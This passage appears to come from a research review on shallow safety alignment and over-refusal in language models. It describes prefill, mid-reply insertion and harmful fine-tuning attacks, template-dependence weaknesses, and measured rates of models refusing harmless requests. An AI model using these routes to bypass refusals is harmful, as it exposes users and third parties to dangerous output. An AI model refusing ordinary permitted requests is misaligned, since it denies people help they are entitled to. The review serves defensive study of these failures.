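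wₜ = 2σ( −βₜ · log[π/π₀] )

The weight is 1 at the start of fine-tuning and falls as the token becomes more likely than it was in the aligned model. If fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely, the weight is 0.02 with βₜ = 2, so further training barely changes the token's probability. With βₜ = 0.1, the weight is still 0.89. The team set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

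After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, attack success was 4.6% with the constrained loss and 88.9% with the ordinary one. The constrained loss also helped when the data was harmless. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise dialogues raised attack success to 23.4% with the ordinary loss but only to 3.2% with the constrained one, and the summarisation scores were nearly the same. The constraint reduced performance more on school maths, where accuracy was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% for the ordinary loss.

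This is strong evidence that the opening tokens matter as much as the shallow-alignment account claims. As a defence, it only works if the defender runs the fine-tuning, for example through a hosted service, because anyone who has the weights can fine-tune with the ordinary loss.

### Do ordinary losses have to be shallow?

Missing examples may not be the only reason safety training mostly affects the start of a reply. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, argue that ordinary losses would favour the opening even with those examples. They define autoregressive consistency as a model's tendency to continue whatever reply is under way. Their theorem assumes an idealised case in which, after some number of tokens, the base model already gives the next token of a refusal, or of a harmful answer, a probability above 1 − ε, for some small ε.

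1. A model computes a raw score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. If one token already has nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores barely change the probabilities. The matrix that describes this sensitivity has a norm below √(2ε).
2. Training changes the probabilities only by changing the scores. If C bounds how strongly the scores respond to the model's weights, the gradient of the probabilities is below C√(2ε).
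3. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient from a late token is the gradient of its probability divided by the probability itself, so it is below C√(2ε)/(1 − ε). Direct preference optimisation combines terms of the same kind from the preferred and rejected replies, and these are small for the same reason.
4. One small training step therefore leaves the late tokens almost as predictable as before. The argument repeats for each later step with a slightly larger ε.

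After a fixed number of steps, the model's late predictions are still close to those of the base model.

The proof also assumes that the gradients and second derivatives stay bounded, and that the learning rate is small enough for the number of steps. The result depends heavily on the learning-rate condition, because it limits how far the weights can move at all. The theorem also assumes that training succeeds in aligning the opening, and proves only that the later tokens change little.

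The near-certainty assumption is the bigger problem. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities in base Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that they rose sharply after the first few tokens, but they defend values of around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language and present this as a soft version of the assumption. With ε = 0.01, the bound in step 2 is 0.14C. With ε = 0.5 it is C, which rules out nothing, since the norm in step 1 can never exceed 1. A token with probability 0.5 also has a loss factor of 0.5, so it still gets a substantial training signal.

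So the theorem identifies a real pressure towards shallow alignment, but it probably doesn't explain why alignment is as shallow as it is in practice. The lack of training examples in which the model starts a harmful answer and then stops seems more important. Without them, even a large gradient on the later words of a refusal would teach the model only how to continue refusing.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives the result differently, from the harmfulness of the whole reply. In this analysis, the gradient at a position is the covariance between the harm expected after each possible next token and the gradient of that token's log-probability. If a reply is already harmful whatever comes next, the expected harm is the same for every token, so the covariance is zero and the position provides no training signal. On this account, a late token could be very hard to predict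 and still provide no signal. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, also attribute shallow alignment to training signals that weaken later in the reply. They locate the parts of a reply where training is unfinished by finding tokens that the base model still gives a higher probability than the aligned model does.

Shallow alignment isn't inevitable, since some training methods also change the model's behavior later in a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much less likely each token of an unsafe reply became after training. At positions 20 to 100, a staged curriculum raised the average drop in log-probability from 3.3 to 9.0, so a typical token became about 8,000 times less likely instead of 27 times. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains a model to reason about safety, reports that divergence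 from the base model stays high throughout replies to safety prompts and low on general ones. Divergence only shows that the model has changed, and attacks are needed to test whether the change protects anything.

### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

If models tend to continue whatever is under way, the start of the reply is only one place to attack. Lyu and colleagues tested this by cutting off a refusal at a random point and adding a short piece of a harmful answer. This random insertion attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it, even though the reply had begun with a refusal. (Such a reply could also mislead a guard model that has learned to treat refusal wording as a sign of harmlessness.)

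Their adversarial alignment loss trains on the insertion point where the model is weakest. For each harmful request, it creates 32 partial replies τ by inserting harmful text at random points in a refusal. It scores each one by

Φ(τ) = H(τ) − R(τ)

where H is the average log-probability per token of continuing the harmful answer and R is the same average for the likeliest of four ways to restart the refusal. The partial reply with the highest score, τ*, is the one from which the model is most inclined to continue with harmful text. Training then minimises

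loss = λ · E[ −log π(r | τ*) ] + (1 − λ) · E[ −log π(y′ | x′) ]

with λ = 0.5, so that the model learns to produce the refusal r from τ* while keeping its ordinary abilities. The table compares this with ordinary refusal training and with recovery training on prefilled text, all on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Both methods that used harmful text trained on pieces of 50 tokens. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

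| Training | Insertion, 25 tokens | Insertion, 100 tokens | Prefill, 25 tokens | Prefill, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6 | 85.8 | 75.3 | 84.3 |
| Recovery from prefills | 18.4 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 20.9 |
| Worst-case insertion | 2.7 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 21.2 |

Lyu and colleagues conclude that recovery training transfers poorly to insertions. That seems a little harsh, since it prevented about three quarters of the short insertions that worked after ordinary training. But it clearly works less well against insertions than against the attack it trained on. Insertion training narrows this gap on Llama 2, with almost no loss of protection against prefills. On Gemma-2-9b-it, attack success with 25 prefilled tokens was 13.8% after insertion training and 7.1% after recovery training, so part of the weakness had moved back to the start of the reply.

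Insertion training also reduced the success rate of optimised suffixes from 34.5% to 2.5%, and of two rewording attacks from 7.5% and 5.5% to 1.0% each. The baseline was the original chat model, not one given extra training on ordinary refusals or on prefills, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from searching for the worst insertion point.

### Checking again during the reply

Recovery training also becomes less effective as the harmful text at the start of a reply gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) prefilled replies with tens to thousands of tokens of harmful text. After 500 tokens, Gemma-2-9b-it refused 0.4% of AdvBench requests, and a version with recovery training refused 58.1%. This is a fair amount of generalisation, since Qi and colleagues describe training on prefills of at most 100 tokens, but it is far from reliable.

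Recovery training did not make the same model more resistant to AutoDAN, an attack through the prompt, which succeeded 94% of the time against the recovery-trained Gemma and 92% against the original. In the Llama-3-70B experiments, recovery examples had halved this attack's success rate, so whether they help against prompt attacks seems to depend heavily on the model or on details of the training.

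*Any-Depth Alignment* proposes a defence that does not change the model's weights. At intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the serving software copies the unfinished reply and appends to it the template marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The model then writes up to 20 more tokens on the copy. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the real reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the real reply. When the reply already contained 500 tokens of harmful text, this method raised Gemma-2-9b-it's refusal rate to between 79.2% and 93.6% on four sets of requests.

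According to the paper, the model's safety judgement has become concentrated at this marker because safety training has so often placed a refusal right after it. The defence can exploit this reliance on a surface cue because the operator of a hosted service controls the template.

A second version skips the extra text and applies a linear classifier to the model's activations at the inserted marker. It caught at least 99.7% of the harmful 500-token prefills on each of the four sets. It also cut the average success rate of four prompt attacks on Gemma from over 50% to 2%. Rewording a request can hide its intent at the start, but the attack only works if the answer eventually becomes harmful. Consistent with this, harmful and harmless conversations were hard to distinguish using the marker's activations at the start of a reply and became easier to distinguish as the reply grew.

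The classifier flagged 0.4% of XSTest's harmless questions. That figure excludes Gemma's own refusals (14.0%), which users would still see. Some harmful text can also get through before a check stops the reply, and anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can turn the checks off.

### Putting the decision first

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, take the opposite approach to deepening. If a few early tokens control the whole reply, they argue, those tokens are the best place to put a real decision. Their model first writes a line that assesses the user's intent, then a label, COMPLY or REFUSE, and only then the reply. (Other designs give this role to a single explicit classification token.)

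The label makes the reward simple. Each training conversation is built to be either harmful or harmless. The model earns 1 if it labels the last turn correctly and then writes a reply, and 0 otherwise, so no second model has to judge the reply. Without the reply requirement, the model could earn full reward on harmful conversations by writing REFUSE and stopping.

The method is meant to stop multi-turn attacks. Ma and colleagues trained on five such attacks, mixed equally with ordinary conversations, and tested on five benchmarks. The average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Prompting the untrained models to use the same format gave 66.3% and 71.8%, so much of the improvement came from the reward. On attacks written by people, which were absent from training, the share rose from 38.0% to 58.5% for Llama and from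 22.3% to 75.2% for Qwen, so many of these attacks still worked.

The loss of helpfulness was larger than the paper's description of it as modest suggests. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. On XSB, both models ended up refusing more than half of the harmless prompts. Stating intent explicitly evidently does not guarantee that the decision depends on it. The harmless half of the training data may be partly responsible. It matched the harmful conversations in form and length, but it consisted of everyday chat, which contains few alarming words, so those words probably still predicted the right label.

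The experiments on the decision line are more convincing. Removing the line but keeping the assessment did more damage than any other change, and under human-written attacks it left the model less safe than the one with no defence. Overwriting the label with REFUSE made even the untrained models reply safely every time, much as base Llama 2 did when its reply was started with an apology. Overwriting it with COMPLY made the untrained models unsafe, but the trained ones still gave mostly safe replies, so training had changed the reply as well as the label.

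Prefilled text is still a weak point. Ma and colleagues forced the label to REFUSE and then supplied the start of a harmful reply. A few tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model held up better and declined gradually, but the trained Qwen model did only slightly better than the untrained one. The team excludes such attacks from its threat model, in which the attacker can write only the user's messages. That exclusion is reasonable for a chat service without prefilling, but not for open-weight models. The team also used fixed attack scripts, so an adaptive attack on the assessment remains untested.

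### What survives later fine-tuning

Later fine-tuning can remove a deeper refusal, which limits its usefulness. In tests by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the recovery-trained Gemma's refusals from 90% to 10% when 100 tokens of harmful text were already in place. The classifier on the template marker still caught more than 99% after 1,000 steps, so the model still represented harmfulness internally even though it rarely refused. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a model to accept harmful instructions.

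Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trace part of the problem to stock refusals, which are unlike the rest of what a model writes. In one experiment, a model learned a fixed refusal about as fast as an unrelated fixed sentence, reaching near-perfect reproduction within roughly 100 steps. Both also produced large gradients, with norms of 58.6 for the refusal and 54.4 for the unrelated sentence, compared with 7.3 for safe replies written for each request. Targets that require such large changes may be easy to overwrite later, although this comparison does not separate the effect of stock wording from that of length.

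The proposed alternative, NEST, replaces the stock refusal with an explanation of why the particular request is harmful. This resembles Kim and Kim's reason-only training, but the aim is to make safety last through later fine-tuning. The team trained three base models on 1,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless instructions, then fine-tuned them on 10,000 more harmless ones. Some versions also used the recovery method from Qi and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies to AdvBench requests before and after the second round of training.

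| Safety target | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 49.3 → 74.8 | 23.9 → 86.5 | 41.9 → 79.8 |
| Stock refusal with recovery | 64.8 → 76.4 | 15.7 → 85.2 | 77.4 → 82.0 |
| Explanation | 28.8 → 58.7 | 10.5 → 70.1 | 35.1 → 60.6 |
| Explanation with recovery | 36.8 → 68.8 | 15.4 → 74.2 | 63.8 → 79.5 |

Explanations did better than stock refusals at both stages on all three models. Recovery training made safety worse in five of the six comparisons, which cover each model before and after the second round. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues suggest that putting unsafe text before a refusal in the training data can lead the model to produce unsafe text itself. They also say that deeper supervision reduces the loss of safety. On Llama, unsafe replies rose less, but mainly because the model was already unsafe before the second round.

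This is consistent with the earlier success of recovery examples against prefills, because AdvBench requests are direct questions with no attack. Qi and colleagues also started with a chat model that already refused such questions, whereas this team started with base models that did not. Recovery training may help only after a model has learned to refuse at the start of a reply.

Explanations had a smaller advantage when the team counted only replies with usable harmful detail. The Llama-3-8B rate was then 20.8% with explanations, 23.5% with stock refusals and 27.5% without safety training. Preference training gave much lower harmful rates at first, but they rose sharply after fine-tuning on harmless instructions. A Mistral model trained on standard preference pairs gave harmful replies to 0.06% of AdvBench requests before this fine-tuning and 75.4% after it. With pairs chosen to favour natural,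 helpful safe replies, the figures were 0.19% and 71.3%.

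## Why do models refuse harmless requests with alarming words?

Stock refusals lead models to refuse harmless requests, including some with no alarming words. Stock refusals are also easy to erase with later fine-tuning.

Commercial models now pass the older over-refusal tests almost completely, but they do worse on harder ones, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026). OR-Bench-Hard is a set of harmless requests that strong models tend to refuse, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 left about 24% of them unanswered. A separate classifier blocked nearly three quarters of the unanswered requests before they reached the model, so retraining the model would help only with the rest.

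### How a refusal trigger forms

Xue and colleagues use the term "refusal trigger" for harmless wording that a model learns to associate with refusal because it appeared in harmful training requests. In a training request to create a fake testimonial video, only the deception is harmful, but the model also learns to associate "create a video" with refusal. It may then refuse to help someone create a birthday video, an example Xue and colleagues give.

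To extract triggers, the researchers gave each harmful training request to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which listed the harmless events in the request and then wrote a harmless version that kept all of them. For example, a request about stealing documents from a filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. If GPT-4o would not answer the harmless version, the researchers tried again. Each trigger in the experiments is therefore a whole request, so the results can't show which phrase in it causes a refusal.

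The team tested the triggers on the Llama 3 model whose refusals an outside developer had removed. It refused 3.6% of them before safety training and 100% after training on harmful requests alone. When harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71%. The team also had GPT-4o rewrite the triggers to be progressively less like the originals. Refusal fell to 45% on the loosest rewrites, which could drop several objects and actions.

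We would expect this if refusal spreads from the training requests to similar requests. The same test on Llama 2 is harder to interpret because, before the extra training, the model already refused 22% of the triggers and only 3% of the loosest rewrites. After the training, it refused 67% of the triggers and 32% of the loosest rewrites.

### Harmless data that matches the triggers

Mixing general instructions into the safety data is the standard remedy, but it did not stop this Llama 3 model from refusing nearly all school maths problems. Xue and colleagues replaced the 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset with 248 harmless examples built from the triggers. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests refused and harmful requests answered.

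| Test set | Before safety training | With Alpaca | With trigger-matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests (Koala), refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| JailbreakBench harmless half, refused | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 |
| School maths (GSM-8k), refused | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Database queries (SQL-1k), refused | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| OR-Bench-Hard, refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| SORRY-Bench, answered | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
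| JailbreakBench harmful half, answered | 80.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| HEx-PHI, answered | 84.6 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

The matched data nearly eliminates refusals of maths and database questions, though it modestly reduces safety. The model still refuses more than half of the harmless requests that most resemble harmful ones. In this experiment, refusals rose above their original level on all five harmless sets, so the paper's statement that they fell below it is wrong.

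Xue and colleagues attribute the small effect of so much generic data to the difference between Alpaca and the harmful requests. Alpaca contains few harmless requests with the triggers, so a model can answer every Alpaca instruction and still refuse anything that resembles the safety data. This explains the refusal of the birthday video better than the refusal of the maths problems, which share little wording with requests for crime. A plausible explanation for the maths problems is that the model learned to recognise Alpaca's style and refused whatever lacked it. Matched data would also prevent this, because its harmful and harmless examples share a style, so the model couldn't use style to decide whether to refuse.

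Another experiment is further evidence that a close match matters. When the team trained on rewritten triggers that could each drop one object or action, the model refused 55% of everyday requests, almost as many as with Alpaca. The share of SORRY-Bench requests it answered fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. That is a surprisingly large change for such a small edit, so the result needs replication.

How much safety the model loses depends on the training method. With reinforcement learning, matched data cut refusals on the harmless half of JailbreakBench from 67% to 18%, but the model answered 25.3% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, compared with 8.2% when trained with Alpaca data.

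### Separating similar prompts before safety training

Matched data gives the model counterexamples during safety training. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead try to prevent refusal from spreading to harmless prompts. Their starting point is that refusals of harmful prompts and of harmless prompts with alarming words rise together as safety training proceeds.

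A simplified model shows why. Suppose the refusal score for a prompt x is w·h(x), where h(x) is the list of the model's activations and w is a list of weights. One training step that raises the score on a harmful prompt x adds a multiple of h(x) to w. The score on another prompt x′ then changes by

change in score = η · g · h(x′)·h(x)

where η is the learning rate and g is the size of the error on x. The house and balloon questions share most of their words and their grammar, so their activations probably overlap heavily, and a step that teaches the model to refuse one will also push it towards refusing the other.

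For a full network, Lu and colleagues use the equivalent expression

Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's raw token scores on the training example, and A converts changes in raw scores into changes in log-probability. K is the product of the gradients of the raw scores for the two prompts and measures how much an update made for x carries over to x′. The analysis covers only the first token of the reply, on the grounds that this token largely decides whether the model refuses.

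Researchers estimated K, a measure of similarity between prompts, for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts with alarming words and 25 ordinary prompts. K was high between the harmful prompts and the harmless ones with alarming words, and ordinary safety training barely changed it. The researchers concluded that this similarity comes from pretraining and that safety data alone will not remove it.

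Their method, discernment via contrastive refinement, therefore adds a short stage before safety training. It uses 250 harmless XSTest questions and 500 harmful prompts from another data set, with no replies. For each prompt i in a batch of B, let sᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between its activations and those of prompt j at a middle layer. The contrastive loss, known as Circle loss, is

loss = (1/B) Σᵢ log( 1 + Σₚ exp[−γ·aₚ·(sᵢₚ − 0.75)] × Σₙ exp[γ·aₙ·(sᵢₙ − 0.25)] )

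aₚ = max(0, 0.75 − sᵢₚ) and aₙ = max(0, sᵢₙ − 0.25)

Here p runs over prompts with the same label as i, n runs over prompts with the opposite label, and γ is 16. The loss pulls prompts with the same label together until their similarity reaches 0.75, and pushes harmful and harmless prompts apart until their similarity falls to 0.25. It gives far more weight to the pairs the model confuses most. A harmful and a harmless prompt with a similarity of 0.85 contribute e^5.76, or about 317, to the last sum, while a pair at 0.35 contributes about 1.2. A small language-modelling term helps preserve the model's other abilities, and the layers above the chosen one stay frozen.

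Lu and colleagues offer a proof that separating the activations must also lower K, but it contains an error. They show that A ≤ B and B ≥ C, then conclude that A ≤ C, which does not follow. The claim still has some empirical support, because the measured K between harmful and alarming-but-harmless prompts fell substantially after the contrastive stage.

The extra stage took under a minute. With this stage and the same safety training as the baseline, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 71% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, up from 34%, and Llama-3-8B complied with 85%, up from 59%. The share of safe replies to harmful prompts fell by only one or two percentage points. Without the extra stage, adding the XSTest questions to the ordinary safety data raised Qwen's compliance to 53% and left Llama's at 59%.

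Xue and colleagues succeeded with 248 matched examples, which seems to conflict with this result, but those examples were their only harmless data. Here, the XSTest questions made up about 1% of a mixture that was mostly Alpaca. The comparison shows that contrastive training got more out of a small set of examples, but it doesn't rule out ordinary training on matched data.

The treatment also reduced answer quality. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the treated models' answers beat the baseline's in about 46% of comparisons for the two larger models, and Llama's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 45% to 39%. Surgical, an earlier method that edits activations while the model runs, achieved similar compliance on Qwen2.5-7B but a win rate of just 36%.

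The harmless and harmful prompts came from different collections, so the contrastive stage could have taught the models to recognise XSTest's style instead of harmless intent. If so, a model should also accept XSTest's harmful questions, which have the same style. Lu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B refused more of these questions as safety training went on, while its compliance with the harmless ones stayed high. This is evidence against the style explanation, at least for the smallest model.

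### The wording of the training replies

Kim and Kim tried removing the stock refusal from the training replies, moving it, varying it and replacing it with a pleasantry. Each version of the data combined 256 harmful requests with 1,024 general instructions. The table shows the percentage of requests that the resulting Llama-3.1-8B models complied with.

| Reply to harmful training requests | AdvBench (harmful) | MaliciousInstruct (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) | OKTest (harmless) |
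|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 2 | 4 | 44 | 46 |
| Stock refusal alone | 3 | 2 | 48 | 44 |
| One of 15 refusals, then reason | 2 | 2 | 55 | 55 |
| Reason, then stock refusal | 2 | 4 | 60 | 54 |
| Reason alone | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |
| Reason in generic terms | 3 | 2 | 66 | 60 |
| Reason that names the requested act | 4 | 5 | 80 | 72 |

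Opening replies with a thank-you did nearly as much damage as opening them with an apology, even though a thank-you expresses no refusal. In this data the phrase opened every reply to a harmful request, so writing it amounted to labelling the request as harmful, and the model could learn that label from surface cues. Varying the refusal or moving it to the end weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

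To test whether models refuse harmless requests because stock refusals are shorter and simpler than reasons, Kim and Kim cut each reason to its first sentence, which made it about as long as a stock refusal. On all four models they trained, the one-sentence reasons still led to substantially more compliance with harmless requests than the stock refusals did. The advantage of reasons also held for models from 2 to 72 billion parameters and for up to 2,048 safety examples.

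The effect also occurs without fine-tuning. When Kim and Kim put worked examples in the prompt of the Llama model they had not fine-tuned, giving only reasons in the two safety examples raised XSTest compliance from 52% to 81%, while AdvBench compliance rose from 4% to 6%. Gradient starvation can't explain this result, because no weights changed. The model presumably learned in pretraining to continue the pattern of a fixed opening.

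The researchers measured each word's influence by blanking it out of the question and recording how much the model's uncertainty about the first token of its reply changed. They then inspected the results for 79 XSTest questions by hand. For the model trained on reasons, the influential words were meaningful parts of the question in 78 cases. For the model trained on stock refusals, this was true in only 7 cases, and isolated risky words had the most influence in 48. The difference is large, although the test measured uncertainty rather than refusal itself.

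In the planted-word experiment, compliance with harmless questions about money fell from 60% to 36% when the stock refusal accompanied "money", but it also fell to 42% when the refusal accompanied any of the other four words. Most of the drop for money was therefore a general effect of including stock refusals, which slightly weakens the evidence for a word-specific effect.

### Better discrimination or a higher threshold?

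A model that refuses fewer harmless requests may not have become any better at recognising harm. It may simply require more evidence before it refuses. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate these possibilities with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. Then

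d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.98) is about 2.05. The idea is that each request produces some level of suspicion, with harmful and harmless requests forming two bell curves. The distance between the curves is d′, and the model refuses when suspicion exceeds a threshold, which c measures. A higher c means fewer refusals.

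Suppose a model with a d′ of 2 refuses 98% of harmful requests and 52% of harmless ones. Raising the refusal threshold by one standard deviation lowers these rates to 85% and 17%. This cuts over-refusal by two thirds, but d′ is still 2, so the model separates harmful from harmless requests no better than before.

The refusal threshold is easy to move. Across 13 models, Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts mostly changed the threshold, c, which averaged 0.30 with prompts that emphasised refusing and 0.55 with prompts that emphasised answering. Effects on sensitivity, d′, were smaller and less consistent. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attaching a blank image can also shift the threshold of models that read both images and text. In *RISA* (2026), raising a refusal threshold slightly reduced over-refusal but could also weaken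 protection against harmful prompts. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), strengthening refusal directions inside a model increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

The next table applies the formulas to the published results, with a small correction that keeps z finite when a rate is 100%. Arrows run from the comparison method to the proposed one. The harmless requests come from half of JailbreakBench for matched data, four sets absent from training for contrastive refinement (with results averaged), and XSTest for the changes to replies. Lu and colleagues measured safe replies to harmful prompts, so the table uses those in place of refusals. d′ depends on how hard the test requests are, so it is only comparable within a row.

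| Change in training | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched data, Llama 3, fine-tuning | 100 → 97 | 96 → 56 | 0.9 → 1.7 | −2.1 → −1.0 |
| Matched data, Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning | 100 → 99 | 90 → 75 | 1.3 → 1.5 | −1.9 → −1.4 |
| Matched data, Llama 3, reinforcement learning | 100 → 95 | 67 → 18 | 2.1 → 2.5 | −1.5 → −0.3 |
| Contrastive stage, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72 → 81 | 23 → 12 | 1.3 → 2.1 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
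| Contrastive stage, Qwen2.5-7B | 95 → 94 | 28 → 12 | 2.2 → 2.7 | −0.5 → −0.2 |
| Contrastive stage, Llama-3-8B | 93 → 91 | 18 → 9 | 2.4 → 2.7 | −0.3 → 0.0 |
| Stock refusal removed, Llama-3.1-8B | 98 → 94 | 61 → 29 | 1.7 → 2.1 | −1.1 → −0.5 |
| Reason names the act, not generic, Llama-3.1-8B | 98 → 95 | 34 → 20 | 2.4 → 2.4 | −0.8 → −0.4 |

The objection is partly right, since the threshold rose in every row. When the reasons name the requested act, the higher threshold may account for nearly all of the gain. The figures for harmful requests in the last two rows come from MaliciousInstruct. On AdvBench, the result for reasons that name the act is somewhat better, with d′ rising from 2.3 to 2.6.

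When Kim and Kim removed the stock refusal from the training responses and kept only the reasons, Gemma-2-9B's compliance with harmless XSTest requests rose from 44% to 68%, with no increase in compliance on either harmful set. Refusal of plain harmful requests was near its maximum, which could hide a loss of safety, but four harder benchmarks were able to reveal one. On those, Llama-3.1-8B complied with an average of 20% of harmful requests when trained on reasons alone and 21% when trained with the stock refusal as well. These results rule out a pure threshold shift, which would have increased compliance with harmful requests too.

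A higher refusal threshold can't explain Lu and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where safe replies to harmful prompts and compliance with harmless ones both increased. The pattern held with two other language-model judges and a second safety classifier. The larger models improved less, particularly Llama, which complied with more harmless prompts but became slightly less safe.

Training on trigger-matched data made the Llama 3 model much better at telling harmful requests from maths problems, but it is uncertain whether the model also became better at telling them from their close harmless counterparts. JailbreakBench, which tests those counterparts, has only 100 requests in each half, and answering a single harmful request instead of none lowers d′ by 0.4, so the smaller gains in the table could easily be noise. The maths results are much clearer. If the Llama 3 model trained with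 Alpaca had raised its threshold far enough to answer 99% of the maths problems, the formulas predict that it would have refused only about 14% of HEx-PHI's harmful requests. The model trained on matched data refused 98%.

Xue and colleagues' search for stock phrases adds to the uncertainty, because this method can overcount or undercount refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports a 32.8% refusal rate for GPT-5 mini using such a search but 20.9% using a judge, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, which declines more conversationally, the search found 7.0% and the judge 11.5%.

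## Does hiding parts of the prompt during training help?

Matched examples can teach a model that an alarming word does not determine whether a request is harmful. They don't reduce the model's reliance on the chat template, because the template surrounds every prompt in training and no example shows the model how to refuse without it. Some auxiliary objectives address this reliance by hiding part of the prompt during training.

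The most ambitious method is DeShortcut-Align, from Liu and colleagues, which hides the template and adds matched harmless requests. It is for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

### Safety that depends on the template

Liu and colleagues gave models the same harmful prompts with and without the template and counted safe replies using Meta's guard model, Llama Guard. Their main 7B model is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model. Its template gap was 1.2 points before safety training and 12.8 points after supervised fine-tuning. The first gap is small partly because the model gave safe replies to fewer than half the prompts either way, so its rate of safe replies had little room to fall. Qwen3-4B already had a gap of 13.8 points before the team trained it.

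In one published example, STAR-1, an existing safety-trained model, was asked to write fake reviews of a repair shop. It declined when the prompt included the template, but without the template it first continued the user's message in the user's voice and then complied. Continuing the message is a reasonable prediction when no marker ends the user's turn, so some of the lost safety may come from confusion about whose turn it is rather than from misjudging the request. Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal forms at the last template token, which fits this explanation because removing the template removes the position where that signal usually forms.

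Later training can also tie safety to a template. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), a student model trained to imitate another model lost safety faster when the training used a chat template. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) tested ways to repair models after harmful fine-tuning. With one existing repair method, attack success on Llama 2 was 3.1% when the attacker and defender used the same template and 46.3% when the defender used none. The paper's own method kept the rate between 2.1% and 2.4% whichever template the attacker had used, but only if the defender used the model's standard template.

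Developers can use a model's dependence on the prompt template to keep it safer after fine-tuning. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) recommends fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one at deployment, because models lose more safety when fine-tuning and deployment use the same template. This method would presumably stop working if a model behaved identically under every template.

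### From template to keywords in one run

Liu and colleagues tracked the 7B model through a single run of reinforcement learning with GRPO, in which the training objective did not change. In the first 40 steps, reward rose quickly, the template gap widened and over-refusal increased. Between steps 40 and 100, the gap narrowed but over-refusal kept rising. They interpret this as the model shifting its reliance from the template to alarming keywords. After about 100 steps, rewards had saturated and the training signal faded.

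The evidence is better for the first phase than for the second. Over-refusal rose throughout, and a model becoming more cautious about everything would produce the same curves. The gap could also have narrowed because the safety score with the template was already at its maximum while the score without it was still rising.

### Scoring words by hiding them

To find the keywords, DeShortcut-Align hides one token of a harmful request at a time and measures the effect on a refusal the model has already written. For token xᵢ and prompt format m, the token sensitivity score is

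Sₘ(xᵢ) = | (1/n) Σₜ [ log π(yₜ | Xₘ with xᵢ hidden, c, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | Xₘ, c, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ] |

where y₁…yₙ is the final refusal, Xₘ is the prompt and c is the reasoning that came before the refusal. The final score is the average over three formats: the bare request, the request with conversation markers, and the request with those markers and a system prompt about reasoning. In one example, the opening word "Imagine" scored very highly only in the bare format, and averaging reduces the influence of such quirks.

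The table shows a worked example for "blow up a house", with each word treated as one token. The entries are invented values for the refusal's average log-probability per token.

| Hidden token | Bare request | With markers | Full template | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.10 | – |
| blow | −1.70 | −1.00 | −0.40 | 0.73 |
| up | −1.00 | −0.60 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| a | −0.53 | −0.32 | −0.11 | 0.02 |
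| house | −1.40 | −0.90 | −0.40 | 0.60 |

For "blow", the changes are 1.20, 0.70 and 0.30, which average 0.73. The method keeps the highest-scoring tokens, up to 15 or half the request, so it would keep "blow" and "house". GPT-4o then writes a harmless request that contains them, perhaps about how to blow dust out of the vents in a house. DeepSeek-R1 writes a helpful answer, and the method adds both to the training data.

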